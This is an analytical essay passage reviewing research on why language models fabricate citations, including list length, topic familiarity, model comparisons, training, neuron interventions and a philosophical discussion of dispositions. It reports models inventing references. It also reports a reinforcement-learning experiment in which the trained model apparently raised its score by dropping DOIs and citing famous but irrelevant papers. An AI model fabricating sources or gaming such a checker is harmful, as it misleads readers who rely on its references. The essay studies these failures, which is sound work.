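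Newer models still do better in some fields than in others. When GPT-5.5 listed twenty references for each of 1,000 papers at low reasoning effort, Mobini and colleagues verified between 53.3% and 85.6% of them, depending on the field. The sample included only twelve humanities papers and thirteen social science papers. High effort raised the verified share in every field, by 1.8 to 12.0 percentage points. The model's training, the papers and the number of references requested were the same at both settings, so the number of works a model can recall also depends on how much it reasons.

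Studies of a single field show how much models differ within it, but not how much the field itself affects the fabrication rate. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers neurocritical care, a small medical specialty, and reports that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's did not exist.

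### Familiar and unfamiliar disorders

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports a more controlled comparison. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, each with at least twenty citations. The reviews covered three mental disorders that differ in how much research and public attention they receive, with one general overview and one review of digital treatments for each. More than 100 trials had tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

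The researchers searched for every citation by hand and counted it as real if a publication closely matched both its title and its authors.

| Review | Citations | Real | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder, general | 35 | 34 | 1 (3%) |
| Major depressive disorder, digital treatments | 33 | 30 | 3 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder, general | 36 | 30 | 6 (17%) |
| Binge eating disorder, digital treatments | 24 | 13 | 11 (46%) |
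| Body dysmorphic disorder, general | 31 | 21 | 10 (32%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder, digital treatments | 17 | 13 | 4 (24%) |

Across the two reviews of each disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of citations for major depressive disorder, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. The recall model predicts this pattern if GPT-4o can recall fewer works on less familiar disorders.

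For all three disorders, the specialised review contained fewer real works than the general one. The specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder still had a lower fabrication rate than the general one, which seems to contradict the idea that narrower subjects lead to more fabrication. The rate was lower because the specialised review was much shorter, with only 17 citations instead of the required 20.

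The two specialised reviews with 13 real works each show how much the length of a list can matter. If GPT-4o could recall exactly 13 works on each subject, the recall model gives these rates:

binge eating disorder: 1 − (13 ÷ 24) ≈ 46%

body dysmorphic disorder: 1 − (13 ÷ 17) ≈ 24%

These match the observed rates, but only because K comes from the same lists. GPT-4o may have been able to recall other works it did not cite. Still, the whole difference between these two rates comes from the number of citations GPT-4o gave.

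Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so a second run might have produced a different pattern. They also treated the 176 citations as independent in their statistical tests, although the citations came from only six answers. The difference between depression and the other two disorders is large enough to take seriously, but the comparisons within a disorder are much less certain.

Fabrication rates may differ less between broad disciplines than between subjects within a discipline. Linardon and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Mugaanyi and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 27.3% of citations in the natural sciences and 23.4% in the humanities. Each discipline contains both familiar and obscure subjects, so its average can hide large differences among those subjects.

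### How often other works cite a paper

Niimi measures familiarity more precisely, using citation counts. He put the threshold for nearly word-for-word recall at about 1,000 citations in his first report and at 1,248 in the extended study. Both studies use the same 100 references, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Niimi identified this upper threshold by looking at the scores, without a statistical model. He scored each generated reference on its similarity to the real record, with 1 as a perfect match, and saw that the scores clustered near 1 when the natural logarithm of the citation count reached about 7, or about 1,100 citations. The lowest count in the cluster is 1,248. The lower threshold, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of a fitted curve.

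GPT-4.1 also made errors well above the upper threshold. It gave the wrong journal and year for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation (12,218 citations). For a paper with 19,612 citations, it gave the right authors but a title that sounds like a survey's. Niimi suggests that similar famous works can interfere with one another. His regression line predicts an average similarity of about 0.76 at 1,248 citations, which is lower than the 0.80 scored by a reference with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages. Accuracy clearly rises with citation count, but the evidence for a sharp threshold near 1,000 citations is weak.

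The threshold also concerns whether the details are right, a stricter test than whether the work exists. Models often cite real papers with fewer than 1,000 citations. In Naser's audit, the median citation count of the confirmed works ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,130 for GPT-5-nano. The overall medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100, so the models strongly favoured well-known papers. However, half of the free-recall prompts asked for influential papers, which explains some of this preference.

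Only real works have citation counts, so Niimi's method cannot show how often a model tries to recall a little-known paper and invents one instead. Naboulsi came closer by asking about works chosen in advance, some real but little known and others nonexistent. Naboulsi reasoned that a model that fabricates because it cannot retrieve a reference should behave similarly in both cases. If a model fabricated less often for the little-known works, that would suggest it could recall some of them, though it might instead be citing other real works on the same subject.

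### Ten, twenty or thirty references

The first version of *GhostCite* compares lists of ten, twenty and thirty references in an appendix table. The last column below shows the list length multiplied by the share of references that were genuine.

| Model | Fabricated, 10 requested | 20 requested | 30 requested | Genuine references per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.3% | 13.3% | 12.4% | 8.5, 17.3, 26.3 |
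| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 20.1% | 21.0% | 7.7, 16.0, 23.7 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 60.0% | 57.2% | 5.6, 8.0, 12.8 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 75.5% | 65.6% | 70.7% | 2.5, 6.9, 8.8 |
| Phi-4 | 87.8% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 1.2, 2.5, 4.1 |
| Average of all 13 models | 53.2% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 4.7, 9.4, 13.9 |

The average rate hardly changed, and eight of the thirteen models had a lower rate for thirty references than for ten. This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the recall model. Phi-4 gave about four genuine references in a list of thirty, so it should have managed four in a list of ten, but it gave only about one. The results look more as if each reference had the same chance of being genuine, however long the list.

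Averaging over fields could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model can recall at least thirty works in each of thirty fields and none in the other ten. Even if it always gave real works first, its average fabrication rate would be 25% at all three list lengths. Some fields were clearly not all-or-nothing. In "other computer science", for example, DeepSeek's model fabricated 52.5% of its citations. The strict version predicts that the rate in such fields rises with list length, but Xu and colleagues do not report rates for each combination of field and list length.

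Repeated titles also complicate the comparison. For each field and setting, every model answered the ten-reference prompt twelve times, the twenty-reference prompt six times and the thirty-reference prompt four times. Claude Sonnet 4's total of 28,800 citations is exactly the number requested, so the researchers must have counted a title each time it appeared. Because genuine titles recurred more often than fabricated ones, counting each title once would have raised GPT-5's fabrication rate from 51% to roughly 67%.

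Counting a title again when it appears in a separate answer is reasonable, because someone who reads only one answer sees it once. Repeats within a list are a bigger problem. If a model names the same famous paper three times in a list of thirty, counting every mention makes it appear to have recalled three genuine works, which hides the shortage of genuine works that the recall model predicts. Xu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

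GPT-5 was the main exception to the flat pattern, with a rate 13 points higher for thirty references than for ten. Its published overall rate of 50.9% is close to an average over answers, more than half of which were lists of ten. Weighting every reference equally, which counts longer lists more, would raise the overall rate to about 54%.

A shortage of known works doesn't easily explain the results for GPT-5.5 either. Mobini and colleagues obtained two lists of twenty references for each paper, one at low effort and one at high effort. On average, the low-effort list contained 15.7 verified works and the high-effort list 16.9, with about 6.5 in common. Together they contained about 26 different verified works, more than enough to fill one list. Yet 12.4% of the low-effort references had no acceptable match. Some of those may exist, but GPT-5.5 probably invented others before it ran out of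 real works to cite.

### Five, ten or fifteen references

Niimi limited each request to five papers because asking for many at once had produced more fabricated entries in preliminary tests, but he gives no figures. Chen and colleagues tested request size in nine smaller open models, asking each for five, ten or fifteen references on each of 50 computer science topics. The share of references with a correct title fell in every model as the number requested rose.

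| References requested | Correct titles, average of nine models | Correct titles per list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.7% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 35.6% | 3.6 |
| 15 | 30.1% | 4.5 |

A wrong title does not always mean the work is fabricated, but the share of references with every detail correct also fell, from an average of 4.9% to 2.9%.

Longer lists contained more correct titles, but each additional reference was less likely to be correct. If every reference had had the same chance of being correct, the share of correct titles would have stayed at about 45%. If the models had run out of real works after an average of 2.2, the share would have fallen to 22% for ten references and 15% for fifteen. The actual results were between these two predictions.

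The order of the references helps to explain why the number requested changes the fabrication rate. Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list were the most reliable. Errors increased sharply at the third and then levelled off. They suggest that the models first give the references they remember most reliably.

This pattern could account for the whole effect of list length. Suppose each of the first two titles has a 78% chance of being correct and each later one has a 23% chance. These values reproduce the averages for five and fifteen references, and for ten they give:

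(2 × 78% + 8 × 23%) ÷ 10 = 34%

The observed figure was 35.6%. Asking for more references may therefore do little harm to the first few, and may lower the average mainly because the added ones are less reliable.

The same calculation partly explains why *GhostCite* found so little change. Its shortest list had ten references, so most of them came after the reliable first two. With these values, the share of correct titles would fall by 11 points between five and ten references, but by only another 7 between ten and thirty. The *GhostCite* average changed even less, by under one point, so differences in the models, prompts or repeated titles must also have contributed.

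Accuracy also varied by topic. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share of correct titles ranged from almost zero on some topics to more than 90% on others. Topic could therefore matter much more than whether the model was asked for five or fifteen references, which changed its average by less than 6 points.

### Citation style

Chen and colleagues also requested references in eight citation styles, including APA, Chicago and Vancouver. The style doesn't change which works a language model can recall or how many it must give, so the recall model predicts no effect on the error rate. The error rate for each part of a reference differed by less than four percentage points between any two styles, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

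This is a weak test, however, because whichever style the prompt named, the models had to return every reference in the same structured format, with separate fields for the title, authors, venue, year and DOI. The result does not show what happens when a model writes an ordinary reference list in each style.

### How to test the recall model

The formula for the minimum rate still holds, since a model that can recall only six works cannot give ten different real ones. But the strict version, in which invention begins only when the real works run out, does not fit the evidence. In a better version, each citation's chance of being real would usually fall with its position in the list. The model and the subject would determine how quickly it fell, and the number requested would determine how far down the list the model had to go.

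To test this, researchers could ask a model for one long list of references on each topic, count each title only once, and score the references by position. The topics should range from well known to obscure, and the researchers should know roughly how many real works exist on each. If the strict version were right, each list would start with a run of real references and then contain only fabricated ones. If every reference had the same chance of being real, the fabrication rate would be the same at every position.

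To test whether requesting more references makes even the early ones less reliable, researchers could compare the first five references in a list of fifty with a list of five on the same topic. If they were equally reliable, the larger request would matter only because of the additional references. If the first five were less reliable in the longer list, the size of the request would also be affecting references that the model could otherwise get right.

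The test also needs a version in which the model may stop early. All the main comparisons of list length set a fixed number of references, and models almost always try to reach it. Only one of GPT-5.5's 2,000 lists fell short of twenty. Suppose a model can recall twelve works on a topic and the prompt requires fifty. To reach fifty, it must fabricate at least 38 references, or 76% of the list. If it stopped at about twelve when the prompt allowed "up to fifty", the required number would be responsible for most of the fabrication. If it still gave fifty, the required number could not be the main cause, and the explanation would have to include the model's tendency to keep listing references after it runs out of real ones.

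## What changes when the prompt stays the same and the model differs

If two models fabricate citations at different rates when given the same prompt, the prompt alone cannot explain the difference. Such comparisons can show which features of a model affect fabrication when the prompt asks for references. Because nearly all the prompts do ask, the comparisons leave open whether either model would fabricate citations without a request.

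### Newer and larger models

Naser's audit includes two pairs of successive models from the same developer and two pairs of smaller and larger models from the same generation. The table gives the share of citations that the program failed to match at each threshold.

| Comparison | Threshold 80 | Threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Older to newer: GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% |
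| Older to newer: Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5 | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% |
| Smaller to larger: GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% |
| Smaller to larger: Llama 4 Scout to Maverick | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% |

The larger model did better in both size comparisons. Of the newer models, OpenAI's did better than its predecessor and Anthropic's did worse. At the lower threshold, which gives the more accurate count, OpenAI's improvement shrinks from 34 percentage points to 7, and Anthropic's decline shrinks from 8 points to less than 4.

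OpenAI's improvement may not reflect better recall. Naser's totals probably include references that the models copied from supplied lists. If each model chose five papers from each of its 606 lists, as instructed, 3,030 of its citations would have come from those lists. That would leave GPT-4o-mini with 4,794 citations from memory, or 7.9 per answer, close to the eight that the prompt required. GPT-5-mini would have 525, less than one per answer.

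At the lower threshold, 331 of GPT-5-mini's citations had no match. If all 331 came from memory, they would make up 63% of its 525 remembered citations, compared with at most 27% for GPT-4o-mini. If most came from the lists, GPT-5-mini's recall was excellent. The published totals fit either case, so they show that the newer model gave far fewer references but not that it remembered them better.

Anthropic's decline is harder to dismiss. Haiku 4.5 gave about 900 fewer citations than Haiku 3.5, yet slightly more of them had no match (1,559 against 1,490). Naser suggests three possible causes: training that made the model more cautious in its prose but not in its references, training data with less bibliographic detail, and a lack of citation tests during development. The audit does not provide enough evidence to choose between them. The real works Haiku 4.5 cited were also less famous, with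 a median of 362 citations against 743 for Haiku 3.5. Citing less famous works is harder, which could account for some of the difference.

### Models of 2026

Naser left out the developers' largest models, but later audits include some of them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time. If its rate was the 10.2% at the bottom of the reported range, and each response called for one reference, then about 20% of the references it gave were fabricated. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to give a reference. Models given the same prompt therefore differ in their willingness to guess, and declining to answer can lower a model's fabrication rate, as can knowing the literature.

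In the same audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the right authors less than half as often. The two models did equally well on fabricated citations alone, but a checker that also weighed author accuracy would rate Opus 4.6 much higher.

*Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares six models on a much larger task. Each had to supply citations for the same 63,944 passages of scientific writing, 132,913 citations in all. A program matched 81.9% of DeepSeek-V3.2's citations to a bibliographic database, 70.5% of GPT-5.1's and 39.5% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Another model with web search then examined 100 unmatched titles from GPT-5.1 and 100 from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

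| What the unmatched title turned out to be | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| A real work that the program had missed | 21% | 3% |
| A real work under an inaccurate title | 51% | 24% |
| Fabricated | 28% | 73% |

Multiplying the unmatched share by the fabricated share gives a rough fabrication rate for each model:

GPT-5.1: 29.5% × 28% ≈ 8%

Claude 3.5 Haiku: 60.5% × 73% ≈ 44%

Unmatched citations were twice as common for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for GPT-5.1, but fabricated ones were more than five times as common. A matching program can therefore understate the difference between two models as well as exaggerate it. GPT-5.1 is a newer model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two developers.

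Performance can also change when the prompt and the trained model both stay the same. For example, Mobini and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's references were more verifiable at higher reasoning effort. In these comparisons, "the model" means the trained parameters together with the settings used to run them.

### What further training changes

Models from different developers differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a cause. Chen and colleagues made narrower comparisons among open models, asking each one for the same references on the same topics.

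In one comparison, training Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to follow instructions made almost no difference to its recall. When asked for five references, the base version got 57.1% of titles right and the instruction-trained version got 55.2%. When asked for fifteen, they got 32.5% and 34.4%.

In Naboulsi's experiment, by contrast, base models and post-trained models reacted very differently to a request for citations, and most of the base models cited less when asked. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues forced every answer into a structured list of references, which even a base model had to produce, while Naboulsi let the models answer freely. Together, the results suggest that instruction training affects whether a model gives references when asked more than which references it can recall, though the evidence on recall comes from a single pair of models.

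Model size mattered more. When asked for fifteen references, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got 29.1% of titles right and the 32-billion version got 40.2%. Chen and colleagues also tested versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of its R1 model, and they conclude that this kind of training damages citation recall. The damage was clear in the smaller model, whose share of correct titles fell to 10.9%. The larger model's share fell only to 35.8%, and it hardly fell at all when the model was asked for five references.

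Training can also target fabrication directly. In a Stanford course project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. For each medical question, the model wrote four answers. A program looked up every reference in Crossref and OpenAlex and scored the answer:

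score = (real references − 2 × false references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

An answer with no references scored −1. Training then shifted the model towards whichever of the four answers had scored above their average.

After 750 training steps, the share of references that the program judged false had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7% on 40 new questions, with four answers to each. The average number of references rose slightly, from 7.24 to 7.70 per answer, so the model did not improve its rate by citing less. The number of verified references rose by 71%. But the number of false ones per answer hardly moved:

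before: 7.24 × 85.5% ≈ 6.2

after: 7.70 × 76.7% ≈ 5.9

The training mostly added real references to answers that still contained about six false ones.

Some of the gain may also come from how the checking program treated DOIs. It penalised a reference whose DOI led to a different paper, and the share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14% during training. A model can improve its score by leaving a wrong DOI off a reference to a real paper, without citing any more real works. Goyal's other findings suggest that the cited works changed too. The trained model mentioned the *New England Journal of Medicine* 89 times, up from 68. The score rewarded references for existing, whether or not they were relevant, and when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the model moved away from a study on that subject towards better-known papers on anxiety and epilepsy.

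Ignoring the small penalty for uncited sentences, an answer with references scores better than the −1 for citing nothing only if more than a third of its references are real. About 15% were real before training and about 23% after, so the model would have scored higher on average by giving no references, yet it kept giving seven or eight. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled answers. If the model almost never left out references, training had almost no such answers to reinforce.

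Goyal ran the training only once for each setup and used the same 40 questions to choose the best stage of training and to report the result, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model, without this training, had a rate of 68.5%, lower than the smaller model reached after training, so on this task a larger memory lowered the rate more than a reward for accuracy did.

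### Changing individual neurons

Chen and colleagues went further and altered a model while it was running. Their target was Qwen2.5-32B, which contains about 1.77 million neurons of the kind they studied. A neuron here is a unit that computes one number, its activation, and passes it on to the rest of the network. They measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output:

contribution = |activation| × (size of the neuron's outgoing weights) ÷ (size of the layer's whole output)

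They averaged each neuron's contribution over the words of one part of a reference, such as the title, and used these averages to fit a statistical model that predicted whether that part was wrong. The fitting method favoured models that used few neurons. They repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that were selected in more than 60% of the fits and whose stronger activity went with errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels for right and wrong, no neuron met these criteria.

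A neuron can be active during errors without causing them. To test whether the selected neurons caused errors, the researchers multiplied their activations by four or set them to zero, then had the model write references again. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each row below shows how often one part of the reference was correct when they altered the neurons selected for that part.

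| Part of the reference | Unaltered | Selected neurons × 4 | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Chen and colleagues read this as causal evidence that the neurons promote false references. Amplifying them lowered accuracy in all five rows. But they did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so any disturbance of that strength might have caused some of the damage. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct authors to 0% and correct DOIs to 2.4%. That looks like general damage, although 99% of the amplified outputs still had a valid format.

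The evidence that switching the neurons off helps is weaker. Compared with the unaltered model, accuracy rose by about six points for titles and authors, barely changed for DOIs, and fell for years and venues. Each condition covered ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt, or about 100 references, so six points means about six references. The gains look larger against the random control because switching off random neurons reduced accuracy. Even that comparison gave a p-value of 0.062, which is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05 and the lowest the test could give with only four usable pairs of results.

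If a larger experiment confirmed the effect, it would show that fabrication depends on particular parts of the model, as the model view holds. The request view could still be true, because a request can only affect the output by changing activity inside the model, and it might do so through these same neurons. Researchers could test this by measuring the neurons' activity on the same topics with and without a request for references.

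### Familiar names and missing knowledge

Interpretability researchers have traced the internal activity that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer a question or decline it. They worked with features, which are patterns of this activity that correspond to a recognisable idea. In this model, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. A name that was common in training activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer.

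The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it answered that it could not find a record of him. The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport, apparently at random.

The same mechanism can fail with references. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less familiar name, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. Some "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and strongly suppressing them eventually led the model to decline. The likely explanation is that recognising Karpathy's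 name switched off the model's default refusal even though it could not recall a paper by him.

The ImageNet paper exists, so this was a false attribution, not a fabricated citation. The mechanism could still help explain fabrication. The seismic design of steel frames appears often in training text, and if a user requests eight papers on it, the model's familiarity with the subject might suppress a refusal even if it can recall only three. Nobody has traced that case. The interventions also worked only when they were very strong, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, so the known features are only part of the mechanism.

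Other researchers found similar internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in a base model, and showed that these signals also affect refusals in the chat model built from it. Post-training seems to have repurposed existing signals. If so, a model learns to recognise names during pretraining, and post-training partly determines how it responds to an unfamiliar name in the prompt.

### Real references recur and false ones vary

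Repeating a prompt gives outside evidence of the same internal difference. In Naser's audit, references that a model repeated across runs were real far more often than those it gave only once.

Agrawal and colleagues used this contrast in 2023 to detect false references without a database. They had a model list titles, then asked it in three separate sessions who wrote each one. If the three lists of authors agreed, the researchers treated the work as probably real. For GPT-4, the method scored 0.878 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

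Checking whether a model names the same authors each time fails when a false title strongly suggests an author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method also depends on random sampling, because a program that always picks the most likely next word will repeat a false reference as consistently as a true one.

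Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the problem lies partly in how models generate text, not only in what training has stored in them. When a model's answers vary from run to run, the variation is evidence that it lacks the reference, but a single answer doesn't show this. The finding supports the model view in one respect, since the difference between true and false references is already present in the model. It also means that missing knowledge doesn't have to lead to fabrication, because a different way of generating the answer could leave out the false references without any change to the stored knowledge.

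### Measuring the two influences

On the joint view, one cannot in general say how much the prompt and the model each contribute to fabrication. The most developed attempt to do so is that of Anh-Hoang and colleagues. Written as formulas, for one model and *n* prompts and for one prompt and *m* models, their two measures are:

prompt sensitivity = (|H₁ − H̄| + … + |Hₙ − H̄|) ÷ *n*

model variability = (|H₁ − H̄| + … + |Hₘ − H̄|) ÷ *m*

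Each H is a hallucination rate, and H̄ is the average of the rates in that formula. If a model hallucinates at 20%, 30% and 40% under three prompts, the average is 30%, the distances from it are 10, 0 and 10 points, and prompt sensitivity is about 0.067.

One study tested five open models on factual questions and summaries, not citations, using five styles of prompt. Llama 2 had a prompt sensitivity of 0.091 and a model variability of 0.045, so the study classified its hallucinations as prompt-dominant. It classified DeepSeek 67B's as model-dominant, with a prompt sensitivity of 0.060 and a model variability of 0.080.

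These labels are stronger than the measures can support. Because each cutoff is a median, some models will usually count as prompt-sensitive however little the prompts matter. The study also lists Mistral 7B as mixed, although it fell below both cutoffs and should be "unclassified" under the study's own rule. Finally, model variability measures distance from the average in either direction, so a high value for DeepSeek 67B may partly reflect its low hallucination rate, which was the lowest of the five models.

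Both formulas measure how much rates vary, not how high they are. If every model fabricated 90% of its references under every prompt, both measures would be zero, and the framework would attribute the fabrication to neither prompt nor model. Even Llama 2, whose hallucinations were supposedly prompt-driven, had an average hallucination rate of 31% across the tests.

To capture combined effects, Anh-Hoang and colleagues add a joint attribution score. For each combination of prompt and model, it takes the rate's distance from that model's average and its distance from that prompt's average, and multiplies the two. It then averages these products over all combinations and divides by a measure of the overall spread:

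joint score = average of (H − model's average) × (H − prompt's average) ÷ (σ_P × σ_M)

Here σ_P and σ_M are the standard deviations of the rates across prompts and across models. Anh-Hoang and colleagues say that a positive score means some combinations amplify hallucination, but the algebra supports a weaker reading. Suppose each rate is the sum of an overall average, a prompt effect, a model effect, and an unexplained remainder. When every model receives every prompt, all the other products cancel and only the average squared remainder is left. The score is therefore zero if the two effects simply add up and positive otherwise, so it cannot distinguish combinations that make hallucination worse from combinations that reduce it.

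### A prompt that helped one model and hurt another

A result from Zhao, Tang and Qian shows why the remainder matters. Their survey-style prompt asked for an overview of related work in three or four categories, with eight citations instead of the baseline's five. The table shows the share of citations their program confirmed to be real.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | Qwen 2.5 14B | Gap between models |
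|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, five citations | 38.1% | 9.0% | 29.1 points |
| Survey-style, eight citations | 47.5% | 2.0% | 45.5 points |
| Change | +9.4 points | −7.0 points | |

Neither change is likely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from +2.8 to +16.2 points for Claude Sonnet and from −10.1 to −4.1 for Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B also did worse with the survey-style prompt, by 3.0 points, and GPT-4o showed no clear change.

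Suppose someone wants to explain why Qwen with the survey-style prompt did so much worse than Claude Sonnet with the baseline prompt, a difference of 36.1 points. One way is to change the model first and the prompt second:

38.1% → 9.0% → 2.0%: the model accounts for 29.1 points and the prompt for 7.0

Another is to change the prompt first:

38.1% → 47.5% → 2.0%: the prompt accounts for −9.4 points and the model for 45.5

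The prompt accounts for 19% of the difference in the first calculation and −26% in the second, where it improved the result. Both calculations are correct, and there is no reason in the data to prefer either order. Averaging them gives the prompt a small beneficial effect of 1.2 points, which doesn't match its effect on either model.

If the survey-style prompt had lowered both models' shares by 7 points, the order would not have mattered, and we could have attributed separate parts of the difference to the prompt and the model. The joint view therefore requires only that their effects do not always add. Shares that move in opposite directions are especially good evidence for this. When both shares move in the same direction by different amounts, the difference may disappear if we measure the change as a proportion instead of in points, but no such change of scale can turn one rise and one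 fall into two rises.

The survey-style prompt changed both the task and the number of citations, so Zhao, Tang and Qian cannot say which mattered. The number of citations alone does not explain Qwen's results well. Qwen gave more references with the survey-style prompt than with the baseline prompt, but its average number of confirmed citations per answer fell from 0.45 to 0.15. A longer list should not contain fewer real works unless the prompt also changed which works the model tried to cite. Claude Sonnet's average, by contrast, rose from 1.9 to 3.8.

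The reversal is also less certain for fabrication than for confirmed existence. Claude Sonnet's share of citations labelled fabricated stayed at about 16%, and its gain in confirmed citations came from those the program had previously left unresolved. Qwen's fabricated share rose from 44.2% to 54.7%. If 16 of every 35 unresolved citations are fabricated, as in the researchers' hand-checked sample, Claude Sonnet's fabrication rate fell from about 37% to 33% while Qwen's rose from about 66% to 75%. If that proportion changed with the prompt, Claude Sonnet's rate may not have fallen, though the prompt would still have affected the two models differently.

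A defender of the model view can explain the pattern by what the models have learned. Zhao, Tang and Qian suggest that Claude Sonnet had enough real references in memory to fill a survey, and Qwen may not have. That would explain why the prompt's effect depends on the model, but the shares would still be missing.

The differences between models almost vanished when researchers supplied the references. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested eleven models by putting papers in the prompt and having each model cite about ten of them. On average, at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the papers shown, and some of those may have been real works recalled from memory. The figure was 0.36% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.22% for GPT-5 mini, the models with the highest and lowest rates in Naser's audit. The prompt still asked for citations, so a request alone does not produce many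 false ones. The results also suggest that differences between models matter mainly when a prompt makes a model rely on its memory.

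## What tests with and without a request can show

Tests that ask a model to cite sources measure how often it fabricates citations, while tests that don't ask measure how often it cites, so neither result can replace the other.

### Models that never cite unasked can still differ

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini gave no detectable citations in Naser's no-request condition, which also forbade citations. When prompts asked for citations, Haiku's fabrication rate was five times GPT-5-mini's at the strict threshold and more than double at the looser one. Nobody could have predicted this gap from the no-request condition, where both models had a measured citation rate of zero.

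The thirteen models that Xu and colleagues tested differed even more when asked for a set number of citations, but they might all cite nothing when not asked for citations.

A model can also give few fabricated citations because it rarely cites. In Naboulsi's experiment, the open model OLMo 2 13B cited something in 5.3% of its answers before post-training and 76.3% afterward. Naboulsi warns that the low fabrication rates for such base models do not show that they are more careful. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model that cited heavily, gave at least one fabricated citation in 47.8% of its answers even without the added request.

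### The argument from dispositions

Philosophers distinguish between having a disposition and displaying it. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) says that an object's actual behaviour never seems necessary for it to have a disposition. The disposition depends on how the object would behave under certain conditions. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) states the simplest version of this idea: something is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response when exposed to the stimulus. By this definition, a model that would fabricate citations on request has that disposition before anyone asks, so a test without a request cannot show that the disposition is absent.

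Lewis rejects this definition as too simple, and some of the counterexamples to it bear on how to test models. In one, a fragile glass is wrapped in packing material. The glass would not break if struck, because the packing absorbs the blow, but it seems no less fragile. An instruction not to cite may likewise stop the citations without changing what the model would do if the instruction were absent.

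A request changes only the text that a model processes, not its trained parameters. This makes it different from the device in another counterexample, which is attached to a dead electrical wire and makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is dead until then. If a request worked like this device, it would create the tendency to fabricate, as the request view holds. On Lewis's definition, an object has a disposition if it has an intrinsic property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. A model's parameters seem to be such a property, so on this definition the model already has the disposition before the request.

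A fabricated citation can also be weak evidence that a model is disposed to fabricate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a styrofoam dish near someone who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever anything strikes it. The dish would break if struck, but not because it is fragile. Similarly, a prompt that demands thirty references and forbids an empty list or any explanation may force a model to fabricate citations when an ordinary request would not.

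Dispositions also come in degrees. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman measure them by the proportion of relevant cases in which the object would respond. If only prompts that request citations count as relevant, GPT-5-mini is less disposed to fabricate than Haiku 4.5. The philosopher Vetter defines a disposition by the response alone, whatever the stimulus, so every prompt counts. On her approach, a model that never cites unasked is less disposed to fabricate than one that does, even if the two are equally unreliable on request. How strongly a model tends to fabricate therefore depends partly on which prompts one counts and how much weight each gets. Philosophers have no agreed way of weighting the cases, and researchers choosing test prompts face the same difficulty.

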